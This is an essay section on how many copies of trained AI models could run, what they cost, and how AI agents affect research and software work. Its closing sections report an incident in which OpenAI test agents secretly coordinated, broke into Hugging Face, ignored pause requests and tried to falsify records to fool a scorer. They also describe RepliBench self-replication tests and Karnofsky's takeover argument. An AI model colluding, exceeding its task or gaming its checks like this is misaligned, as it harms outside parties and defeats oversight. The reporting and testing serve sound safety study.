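Hanson and Shulman both expected the number of copies to rise rapidly, so a rapid rise would not settle their argument. They disagreed about who would control the copies, so the relevant evidence is how far the leading project is ahead of its rivals and whether it sells its best systems or keeps them. Choosing between Christiano and the believers in a sharp takeoff would require knowing what the computers were doing just before the better program arrived. Christiano's own test would take longer to apply, because nobody could judge the result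 until the world economy had doubled within four years or within one.

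## Counting the copies of a trained model, 2020–2026

The writers who disputed the speed of takeoff had to guess how much hardware a copy would need, but large neural networks gave later writers a basis for estimating it. Training such a network consists mostly of running it on an enormous amount of text, so the computers that train it can run many copies of it afterwards. The number of copies they can run at once is roughly the training compute divided by the compute one copy would use in the time that training took.

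### How copies pool what they learn

Training already involves copies. A developer loads the same weights onto many groups of chips and gives each group different text. Each group works out how every weight should change to predict its own text a little better. The groups then average these proposed changes and apply the average everywhere. With n copies, where g₁ to gₙ are the changes they propose and η is the size of the step,

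new weights = old weights + η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n.

After the step, all the copies are identical again, and each has learned from text that only the others read. Solomonoff had imagined a single transfer of memory after a machine's training was complete, but here the transfer happens at every step of training. This is also why a model can learn from ten trillion tokens, a typical order of magnitude for the generation of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A person reading 300 tokens a minute without a break would need about 63,000 years to read that much.

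Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the ability of copies to share what they learn a central part of his warnings after he left Google in May 2023. He compared the copies to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever any one of them learns. People share knowledge through sentences, which carry very little information, and each listener has to work out what to change in their own head, whereas copies of a network can exchange billions of numbers directly. Hinton concluded that digital intelligence might be a better form of intelligence than biological intelligence. He also acknowledged a drawback: the copies need hardware that behaves identically, which takes far more energy than a brain uses. He introduced the term "mortal computation" for the alternative, in which the hardware does not have to behave identically.

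Hinton's argument is about how much one model can know, and it would hold even if the developer ran only a single copy after training. It also requires the copies to keep their weights synchronized. If two copies train separately for months, they may store the same skill in different weights, and averaging them could produce a useless model. Averaging therefore only partly answers Hanson's objection that nobody may be able to merge what a thousand specialists have learned. It works for copies that merge continually, and the result is one generalist. Beyond a certain point, adding copies also helps less and less, because more text per step barely improves the estimate of how the weights should change.

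### Several hundred million copies

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, circulated a long draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. It used comparisons with the brain and with evolution to estimate when developers could afford to train such a system. Her colleague Holden Karnofsky used the same framework to count copies of a trained model in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog, Cold Takes.

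Karnofsky imagined that the first human-level system would arrive around 2036 and could do any job that a person can do remotely from a computer. The calculation is in a footnote. He assumed that training would take 10^30 operations and that running one copy would take 10^14 operations per second. The training compute would then pay for

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of work,

and since a year has 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, this comes to about 3.2 × 10^8 copy-years. He put it as several hundred million copies running for about a year each, or 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

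In the footnote, Karnofsky also explained how these figures differ from Cotra's. He put 10^14 at about a tenth of her central estimate of the compute needed to run the system, and 10^30 at about ten times her central estimate of the training compute that would be available in 2036. Even 10^30 would be enough only on one of her more optimistic assumptions about what training requires. He wrote that her central estimates would strengthen his point, although the system would then arrive later. That can be true only if they raise the training compute more than tenfold, because they also raise the compute needed to run each copy tenfold.

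The answer is in copy-years because the number of copies that can run at once depends on how long the training took. If it took one year, the same computers could run 320 million copies at once. A developer who did the same training in three months would need computers four times as fast, which could run nearly 1.3 billion. Copies can also run around the clock, while a full-time worker works 2,000 hours a year, so 320 million copies thinking at human speed would work as many hours as 1.4 billion full-time workers.

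The count is very sensitive to what each copy needs:

| Operations per second for one copy | Copy-years from 10^30 operations |
|---|---|
| 10^14 | 320 million |
| 10^15 | 32 million |
| 10^16 | 3.2 million |
| 10^17 | 320,000 |

In the last row, each copy needs a thousand times as much computation as Karnofsky assumed. He noted that his population of copies would be over a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google. A population of 320,000 would therefore still outnumber the employees of either company, though it would no longer be comparable in number to humanity.

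Karnofsky's argument about danger relies on that comparison. He wanted to show that AIs no cleverer than people could win through numbers and resources, whereas Bostrom had feared a superintelligence. He assumed that the AIs would coordinate against humanity and left the reasons for later posts. He also called several hundred million copies only a starting point, because the copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to use them more efficiently. A smaller first population might therefore grow into a larger one if each copy earned more than it cost.

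The developer also needs access to the computers after training. If it owns them, it can switch them to running copies the next day, but if it rented them and spent its whole budget on training, it would have to raise the money again. Investors who had paid for a speculative project would probably pay for a proven one, but at 10^17 operations per dollar, a rough figure for 2021, 10^30 operations would cost $10 trillion. The scenario therefore also assumes much cheaper computing.

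### Later counts, and what the copies would do

In most later forecasts, the copies do AI research. In *Continuous doesn't mean slow* (2023), Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, estimated that a laboratory with AI able to replace all its employees could multiply its workforce 100,000-fold. He thought the copies might produce vastly superhuman systems in under a year if they did AI research.

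Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, based his count on prices in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He assumed tens of millions of GPUs renting at $1 an hour each and used the price of GPT-4's output, about 33,000 tokens per dollar, to get around a trillion tokens an hour. He assumed a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, so the GPUs could do the thinking of somewhat under 200 million people. He expected automated researchers to compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less.

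Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, was more cautious about numbers in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace", published the same year. He expected the computers used to train a model to run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He called these copies a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and said they could work separately or collaborate as people do. His main example was biology, where he thought they might make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

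*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, has the smallest population of copies. In March 2027, a fictional company runs 200,000 copies of a model, which together do as much work as 50,000 of the best human programmers would if each worked 30 times as fast. By September, the company has 300,000 copies of a better model, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person.

Multiplying copies by speed makes the forecasts easier to compare, though it ignores differences in ability:

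| Forecast | Copies | Speed relative to a person | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2022 | about 320 million | 1 | 320 million |
| Davidson, 2023 | not stated separately | not stated separately | 100,000 per employee |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | depends on speed | depends on copies | under 200 million |
| Amodei, 2024 | millions | 10 to 100 | at least tens of millions |
| *AI 2027*, September 2027 | 300,000 | 50 | 15 million |

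These figures differ less than the numbers of copies do. But the forecasts are not independent measurements, because they all assume that a copy working at a known speed replaces a known number of people. No forecaster could check that assumption on a system that did a whole job.

*AI 2027* also explains most clearly how little a larger workforce may achieve. Its 200,000 copies are equivalent to 1.5 million programmers, but they speed up the company's algorithmic progress only fourfold, because writing code is only one part of research. Forethought's study of a software intelligence explosion identifies two other obstacles. A fixed stock of computers limits how many experiments can run at the same time, and each new generation of AI may take months to train. The copies run on those same computers, so a laboratory that started as many as possible would have no computing power left for experiments.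 A July 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* series warns that even with millions of virtual researchers, limits on parallel work could delay runaway progress.

By October 2026, Epoch AI was asking whether there would be enough work for hundreds of millions of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision). It estimated that the computers being built could support more agents than the United States has workers. This does not confirm Karnofsky's forecast, because an agent may not be able to do every remote job. But reaching that many agents no longer requires a training run of 10^30 operations.

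### Why doubling the computers might more than double the output

A copy count normally treats the model as fixed. Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Train once, deploy many*, an article for Epoch AI, asked what happens when a developer with more computers also trains a better model. They wrote output as a function f(T, I) of the computation spent on training, T, and on running copies, I, and made two assumptions:

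- For a given model, twice as much running compute gives twice the output, because it pays for twice as many copies.
- A developer can divide the training compute by any factor x and keep the output the same by multiplying the running compute by x^c. In Epoch AI's estimate of this trade-off, c is around 1.

By the first assumption, f(T, I) = g(T) × I for some function g. Setting x = T in the second gives f(T, I) = f(1, I × T^c). Together they imply that output is proportional to

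I × T^c.

A developer who doubles both kinds of computation gets four times the output if c is 1 and 2.8 times the output if c is 0.5. Economists call it increasing returns to scale when doubling the inputs more than doubles the output.

In the formula, doubling the number of copies while T stays fixed only doubles the output. Any gain beyond that comes from training, because an improvement to the weights makes every copy more productive.

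Erdil and Besiroglu then imagined an economy in which AIs make computer chips and use all of them to make more. If K is the stock of chips and q the fraction used for training,

dK/dt = (1 − q) × K × T^c

dT/dt = q × K.

They took c = 1 and q = ½, with K and T both starting at 1. Dividing the first equation by the second gives dK/dT = T, so K = (T² + 1)/2. T then grows at the rate (T² + 1)/4 and becomes infinite after π units of time, much as the research community did in Solomonoff's equations.

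Here too, the infinity mainly shows where the growth model fails. Epoch AI's article shows that increasing returns can continue beyond the limited range of the trade-off if training and running compute grow together, but not indefinitely, because an AI model needs at least about one operation to produce a token. The article also leaves out the fall in prices that much greater output would cause, and it calls unrealistic the growth model's assumptions that chips never wear out and that output rises in proportion to the number of AI workers. *AI 2027* assumed much lower returns from additional workers, at least in research. If doubling the number of copies raised output by only half, most of the increasing returns would disappear when c was small.

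### Few copies at a high price

A few weeks before that article, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord questioned whether developers would keep improving models mainly through training. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), he noted reports that much larger training runs were giving only modest gains. OpenAI's new model o1 answered more mathematics problems correctly when it spent longer reasoning. If developers improved models this way, they would need more inference compute for every task.

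Ord concluded that there would be fewer of the first human-level systems and that they would cost more to run. If each task took 100 times as much computation, the computers used to train them could do only a hundredth as many tasks. Earlier trends suggested that such systems would be much cheaper than human labour from the start, so their owners could use the profits to run more copies. But each tenfold increase in inference compute might raise their cost by up to ten times, until they were more expensive than the people they were meant to replace. In that case, safety researchers could study them, and politicians could see them demonstrated, before they changed society.

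A revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord 2025), adds that the copies might be slower rather than fewer. Amodei's millions of copies could all still run, but at between a tenth of human speed and full human speed, instead of 10 to 100 times human speed. Whether the copies were fewer or slower, the same computers would do a hundredth as much work each day.

The appendix to Ord's essay contains an approximation that explains why the old counts were so high. Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes computation proportional to N × D, and generating one token takes computation proportional to N. Dividing one by the other removes N, because a larger model costs more to train and more to run in the same proportion. If one copy generates s tokens a year, the training compute pays for about

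D / s

copy-years. Ord's rough figure for a model at GPT-4's level is D = 10^13. At Aschenbrenner's 100 tokens a minute, s is about 5.3 × 10^7, so the result is 190,000 copy-years. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as running does, which raises the figure to roughly 570,000.

If Karnofsky's system worked like a language model, his 320 million copy-years would require hundreds of times as much training data. Developers might generate the data artificially, but Ord considered a shortage of good data a possible reason larger training runs were disappointing. The formula also simplifies Ord's own argument. If a model needs 100 tokens of reasoning where it once needed one token, s becomes 100 times as high and D stays the same.

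The reduction is larger if the developer also starts with less training. By Ord's rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training. To make up for a hundredfold cut in training, a developer would have to multiply inference compute by 10^(2/0.7), or about 720. With that cut, training in Karnofsky's example would take only 10^28 operations. Developers usually divide additional training compute equally between more weights and more data, so this smaller model would have a tenth as many weights and each token would take a tenth as much computation. Each copy would still need 72 times as much computation as before, and the developer's computers would be a hundredth as powerful. The 320 million copy-years would shrink to about 44,000. Even this may be too high, since the gains from longer reasoning often level off after a few orders of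 magnitude, according to the revised report.

Stolen weights would be less valuable too. A thief who wanted to run the model on a large scale would avoid the training cost but would still have to pay for inference. In the revised version, Ord added an exception. Someone who wants help with a biological or chemical weapon may need only a few good answers, so high running costs would be a poor defence, and longer reasoning would allow more models to provide those answers.

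Ord also described how developers might bring the computation needed to run each copy back down. They could have a model reason at length and then train a new model to give the same answers immediately. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Google DeepMind published in 2017, learned this way. It searched through thousands of continuations to choose each move, and its developers trained the network to predict the results of the search. They repeated this with the improved network. After 40 days, the program had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, the latter being about the level of a human professional. The search took a great deal of computation during training, but a copy that played well without it needed little computation to run.

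In Go, a program can always determine who won. Ord thought it unclear whether the method would improve a language model very much, since many tasks have no such test. If it did improve the model that much, much of the cost of reasoning would become part of the first-copy cost, and the premise that copies are cheap would hold again.

### Price per token and price per completed task

Prices offer a partial test of Ord's argument, provided that the measure takes account of how many tokens a model uses. *Token Arena*, a benchmark of AI services, does this with a formula for the cost of a correct answer, given by *Token Arena* (2026) as

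C = p × T / A,

where p is the price per token, T the number of tokens used and A the fraction of answers that are correct. Take a model that charges $10 per million tokens, uses 20,000 tokens per question and answers half the questions correctly. A correct answer costs 40 cents. If its successor charges half as much per token but uses 80,000 tokens and gets 80 per cent right, a correct answer costs 50 cents. The price per token has halved, yet the price of the result has gone up by a quarter.

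In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the price of running models on three sets of test questions, in science, mathematics and programming, by multiplying token prices by the number of tokens used. In their data, from April 2024 to November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year among the models that offered the best value, while the price of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year because those models were larger and reasoned for longer.

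The rise supports Ord's premise. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of taking the science test constant, progress on it was only about half as fast. Higher spending explained much less of the progress in mathematics and programming. They cite an extreme case in which OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. But their other result implies that a task that costs $3,000 at first may cost $300 to $600 a year later.

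The price of a model's results can fall because chips improve, because programmers find ways to use less computation, or because competition reduces profits. Lower profits let customers buy more work but do not increase the work that existing computers can do, so cheaper results do not always mean more copies. Gundlach and colleagues attributed a roughly threefold fall in price per year to better algorithms, after using freely downloadable models to remove most of the effect of competition and then allowing for cheaper hardware. On a fixed set of computers, better algorithms would take more than six years at that rate to offset a thousandfold increase in the computation each copy needs.

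Other estimates of the fall in price vary widely. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reported that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. In September 2026, Epoch AI announced that the price of AI was falling by a factor of 13 each year. This second figure tracks the lowest price of completing tasks at a given level of performance, whichever model, reasoning setting or number of tokens that takes.

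Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall in the price per token. He compared 21,024 list prices after adjusting for the models' ability, much as statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality. From January 2025 to July 2026, the adjusted price fell by about 40 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 10 to 59 per cent. All of the fall came in 2025, mostly when new models appeared. The estimate also depends on which tests of ability it uses. When Zhu left out six tests that the models might have seen in training, the fall was about 30 per cent a year and could have been zero.

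An August version of the paper also reported a result for the price per completed task. Zhu withdrew it in the November revision because he had measured each model's token use only once, in the summer of 2026, and had applied that figure to all the earlier months. On his data, the price of a completed task might have risen or fallen. This does not contradict Epoch AI's thirteenfold fall, since his data covered only 14 of the 87 models that had set the lowest cost in Epoch's study. His main index also describes the whole market, while Epoch AI and Gundlach and colleagues looked at the best offers. A buyer who wants cheap copies of a human-level worker will look for the best offer, so the faster rates are more relevant to Ord's argument, though they may be less typical of what customers pay.

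The rate matters because it determines how long human-level systems would stay more expensive than people. If the first one costs several times the wage of the worker it could replace, and its cost then falls steadily, the wait is as follows:

| Yearly fall in cost | Wait if it starts at 10 times the wage | Wait if it starts at 100 times the wage |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold (Epoch AI) | 11 months | 1.8 years |
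| 10-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, upper figure) | 1 year | 2 years |
| 5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, lower figure) | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 40 per cent (Zhu, per token) | 4.5 years | 9 years |

The last row applies only if the number of tokens per task stays the same. At the task-based rates, Ord's period of expensive human-level AI would happen but be short. It might leave time to study the systems, but hardly enough to pass and enforce new laws.

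There may be no such period. A post by Redwood Research, an organisation that works on AI safety, argues that the cost per task has risen because models now complete longer tasks, which would also take a person longer. It compares the costs of using a model and hiring a person for tasks of the length that the model completes half the time. Leading models do these for roughly 3 per cent of what a person would charge, and that share has not increased as they have improved. If a customer could recognise every failure and try again, the cost would double to about 6 per cent. Checking the work could add much more, especially if an expert needed an hour to find a mistake.

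Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord's work on the cost of reasoning, accepts that when a model can already solve a problem by thinking longer, paying for more thinking is often more efficient than paying for more training. But it argues that training also enables models to do tasks that no amount of thinking would have allowed before. Harder tasks often need more steps no matter who does them, so a longer and more expensive answer is not necessarily less efficient. The reply also says the evidence on how this kind of training scales is thin.

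These comparisons use tasks that current models can do about half the time. Ord was concerned with the first system that can do a whole job, and its developers may have to use it on tasks much longer than those it can do reliably. They might then pay for thousands of attempts or very long reasoning to get one success, as OpenAI did on the visual puzzles. The 3 per cent figure for easier work would be a poor guide to the price.

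## What large numbers of running copies have done, 2025–2026

By 2026 AI companies were running agents in large numbers, so some earlier guesses about copies could be checked against events. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents at a time were working on one of its internal platforms. The fictional company in *AI 2027* runs 200,000 copies in March 2027, about seven times as many. The comparison is loose because many agents can share one loaded copy of a model. Anthropic's agents also may not match the scenario's copies, each of which works like an excellent programmer at thirty times human speed.

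In the same post, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, with people still supervising. The company produced both figures itself and used its own models to judge who led the work. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, had already questioned this kind of evidence. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a response to an earlier Anthropic report, cited METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from staff surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

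The figures support Solomonoff's claim that once one machine has been trained, many more can be made cheaply. They are weaker evidence about the wider economy. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which software engineering accounts for nearly half of agents' tool calls through the company's public API. The best evidence on what the copies produce therefore comes from programming.

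### More code than people can read

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally checks before it is merged. The company did not limit its developers' use of AI coding tools.

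The average developer at the company produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when about 90 per cent of the company's pull requests were labelled as written by AI. To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after that developer started using AI, relative to other developers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 per cent at the level of use reached in April 2026. Only a small part of this increase came immediately, and the rest built up with use.

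The size of the effect is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. Two other statistical methods gave smaller estimates, neither clearly different from zero. The company was unusually favourable to AI, so He and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound for the industry. Even there, the gain was 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022 but 12 per cent in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

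Between July 2025 and April 2026 the company's monthly bill for its main AI tool rose twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. If the extra spending caused the whole increase, each doubling of spending bought about 13 per cent more pull requests. Erdil and Besiroglu had assumed that doubling the running compute would double the output. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them, since the pull requests also became larger and some developers were switching from another tool whose cost is not in the figures. But the gap is wide, and it is evidence against forecasts that multiply the output of one copy by the number of copies.

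One reason for the gap is that people have to check the work. The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because it had more developers, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. By these figures, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, while the number that received a written comment rose by about two thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. Careful reading grew with the number of people, as in the earlier example of a thousand researchers who could supervise only so many copies.

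Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. This gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, so it may have more to do with who uses AI than with how reviewers treat it. For contributors classed as "fleet operators", the rate was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before agents were in use, and it later fell below 30 per cent. Another study, *On Autopilot?* (2026), found that when a person and an AI wrote a pull request together, contributors usually closed it without any explicit review.

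In September 2026 the economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang reported that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. At those rates, each release takes more than twice as much coding activity as before. Downloads did not rise in proportion either.

### Whether AI research can feed on itself

Software companies can profit from agents even when most of the extra work yields little, but Good's intelligence explosion requires each improvement in AI to bring about the next one. Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" happen once a machine could design better machines. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reply in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it might not if new ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short.

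They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computers stopped growing. In their model this happens when

r × e × c > 1.

- r is the return to research, or how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, because both had been roughly tripling each year.
- e is the proportional increase in research effort when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score.
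- c is the number of points gained when algorithms become more efficient. They estimate it at 6.5 for each 2.7-fold improvement.

With these values, e has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent per point, for each round of improvement to be faster than the last. If algorithms become three times as efficient, AI gains about seven points. At 15 per cent per point, this triples research effort, which is just enough to produce another tripling.

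Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of e from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when there was little firm evidence that AI helped programmers at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, the seven points would raise research effort 1.9-fold instead of threefold, and each round would add less than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is probably too high, but they also think e is rising, so AI research could cross the threshold later.

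The same paper gives a way to compare better copies with more copies. Older estimates of the trade-off between training and running compute imply that one point on the index is worth as much as 16 to 35 per cent more running copies. The gain to research as a whole also depends on the share of the research budget spent on running them. Combined with the 15 per cent threshold, these figures imply, though Cunningham and colleagues do not say so, that running copies would have to take up at least half of all research spending before progress could sustain its own acceleration. On the lower estimate, even the whole budget would not be enough.

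AI companies do not publish the share of their research compute that they use to run automated researchers, though it was probably small until recently. By one estimate, about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments, and little of the rest can have gone on automated researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. That increase does not show how large the share became, since a share that started at 0.1 per cent would have reached only 10 per cent.

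Copies may also be much better at some parts of research than at others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use one unit of compute, and AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient. The total falls from 2 units to 1.01, so training becomes only about twice as efficient. Further work on the improved process saves almost nothing until the other one improves. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect spurts of progress that may stall.

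These calculations cast doubt on Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" happen, and on Solomonoff's assumption that each halving of the cost of computing would be as easy as the last, but they do not rule out an explosion. In some versions of the model, AI companies use growing revenue to buy more computers and data, which could make up for a weak return to research. This route is slower because someone has to build the computers.

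### The argument from slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades even if the technology improves quickly. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. Electric motors, for example, did little for factories until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them, which took decades.

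Copying does not remove this delay. A copied accountant can start work as soon as its computer is ready, but a company still has to decide which records the copy may see, who is responsible for its mistakes and what the existing accountants will do. Each company has to settle these questions for itself, and in dangerous fields regulators also want evidence that accumulates slowly. Hanson's model has no such delay, because its investors put machines to work as soon as the machines are cheaper than people.

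There is some evidence that firms are adopting AI slowly. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine tenths of whom said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. These results weaken the expectation that capable software will spread through the economy as fast as people can copy it. They do not test Hanson's forecast of 45 per cent annual growth, which concerns machines that can do any job.

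AI may be able to take over the checking and reorganising too. In the company that He and colleagues studied, automated tools reviewed 19 per cent of pull requests at first and 84 per cent by the end, overtaking human reviewers within months of the order to double output. Human reviewers remained overloaded, with about twice as many pull requests each as before. But the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and AI-written changes were not followed by unusually many bug fixes. AI may be able to check research as well. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which an AI model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test fifteen months later.

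New companies may avoid much of the reorganisation by designing their work around AI from the start. The gains in newer code repositories are consistent with this, although those repositories also use more modern technology. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that, in one future Anthropic considers possible, a company of 100 people could do the work of an organisation of 100,000.

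The reply is strongest where mistakes show up quickly. A program that fails its tests can be fixed the same day, but counts of reversed changes miss code that works now and will be hard to maintain in three years. An automated reviewer may also overlook the same errors as the model that wrote the code, especially if both are copies of the same model. Some delays do not come from a shortage of labour. Anthropic itself points out that even a self-improving AI could not learn what a drug does over decades of use, or hold an election earlier than the constitution allows.

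Both sides can find support in the company's experience. Even with unlimited tools and a public order from management, the company took ten months to reach its target, which is slow for software that a developer can install in minutes but far quicker than the spread of the electric motor. Programming is probably the easiest case, because programmers already work on computers and can test much of what they make.

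### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of agents began working together without permission while OpenAI was testing their ability to attack software. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Two accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is the company's summary. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee, who spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long records of what individual agents did. They could not read all of this, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI agreed the scope with them and could remove information that was not public. METR took no payment but accepted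 free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents based on several models. Each agent was supposed to work alone, exploiting a particular weakness in a piece of software and retrieving a hidden string of characters as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a system meant for installing software. One of them set up a message board there. According to METR, roughly 1,200 agents used the board over the next five days and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

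If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6 per cent used the board and no more than 3.5 per cent joined the attack. But many of the others may never have found the board, so these percentages are weak evidence of what they would have done. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined, some perhaps only briefly. They joined even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and wrong. At least one agent refused, according to an excerpt in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the version on the online forum LessWrong.

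The agents divided the work. Some looked for weaknesses, others searched for passwords and similar credentials, and a few coordinated. One agent issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. However, METR had difficulty telling how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Some agents blocked others' work or ignored requests to pause.

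The attack was also pointless. The agents were trying to learn how an automated scorer worked because the published description of the test suggested that the scorer would reject a string obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test did not check for this. Most of the agents already had the right string, so days of work by hundreds of them did not improve their scores. Running many copies did not correct the mistake, because they all relied on the same description.

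### What the incident shows about coordination

The incident bears on the dispute between Shulman and Hanson about whether copies would act as a unit. Shulman had imagined superorganisms whose members would sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Some agents did run experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but would give the others useful information. But the agents that recruited them often picked ones that had little budget left or no longer expected to pass. A selfish agent with nothing to lose might also have helped, so this is only weak evidence for the loyalty that Shulman described. The quarrels on the board fit Hanson's view that large groups are hard to hold together.

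Agents with different weights cooperated too. An internal research model drove the attack, but agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, also took part. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication came from training in which it deliberately let agents work together on the same task. If so, OpenAI taught the agents to cooperate, and they then did so where they should not have. That supports the view that being easy to copy does not by itself make AI systems act together.

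The agents shared what they learned as people do, by writing short messages for others to read, rather than by averaging changes to their weights, the method Hinton had described. Deleting the messages therefore deleted much of what the group had learned. OpenAI had done this by accident in early July, when it rebuilt the software system where an earlier message board had grown up. Agents created a new board on the day the rebuilt system went into service. The model still had the same tendencies, so new running copies could repeat what earlier ones had done.

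Karnofsky's argument that AIs could defeat humanity through sheer numbers assumed that they would coordinate against people. The incident makes part of that assumption more plausible, because hundreds of agents coordinated against their developer's rules and harmed another company. It leaves open whether AIs would coordinate with the aim of opposing people. These agents were trying to pass a test, and in the cases METR saw, they tried to falsify records to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

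The incident also shows how easily people can miss what many copies are doing. An OpenAI team had seen some use of a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, six days after the main intrusion into Hugging Face. On the same day, agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

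### Tests of self-replication

OpenAI started all of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the board in the incident, including new groups on 10 and 11 July. The agents did not copy themselves, and activity dropped after many runs ended on 12 July. The danger arose because OpenAI ran many copies and they communicated in ways it had not allowed.

In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups. The tasks cover four abilities that a model would need to replicate itself: obtaining money and computers, getting hold of its own weights, starting a copy on another machine and keeping that copy running. The institute tested these abilities separately and did not let a model replicate across the real internet.

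"RepliBench" (2025) concluded that none of the five models tested posed a credible threat of self-replication, though they could do many of the parts and were improving quickly. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and in 9 when only the hardest versions counted. The models had most trouble with passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running reliably.

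These scores make success look more likely than it would be in practice. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model that passes half the time under this rule succeeds in about 7 per cent of single attempts. Outside a test, one failure might alert a cloud company or the model's owner and prevent a second try. A model also has to complete every step in sequence. With a 60 per cent chance at each of four independent steps, it would complete all four 13 per cent of the time.

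In December 2025 the institute reported that success rates in its self-replication tests had risen from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. It still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, because the tests were simplified and people and software monitor real systems for intruders.

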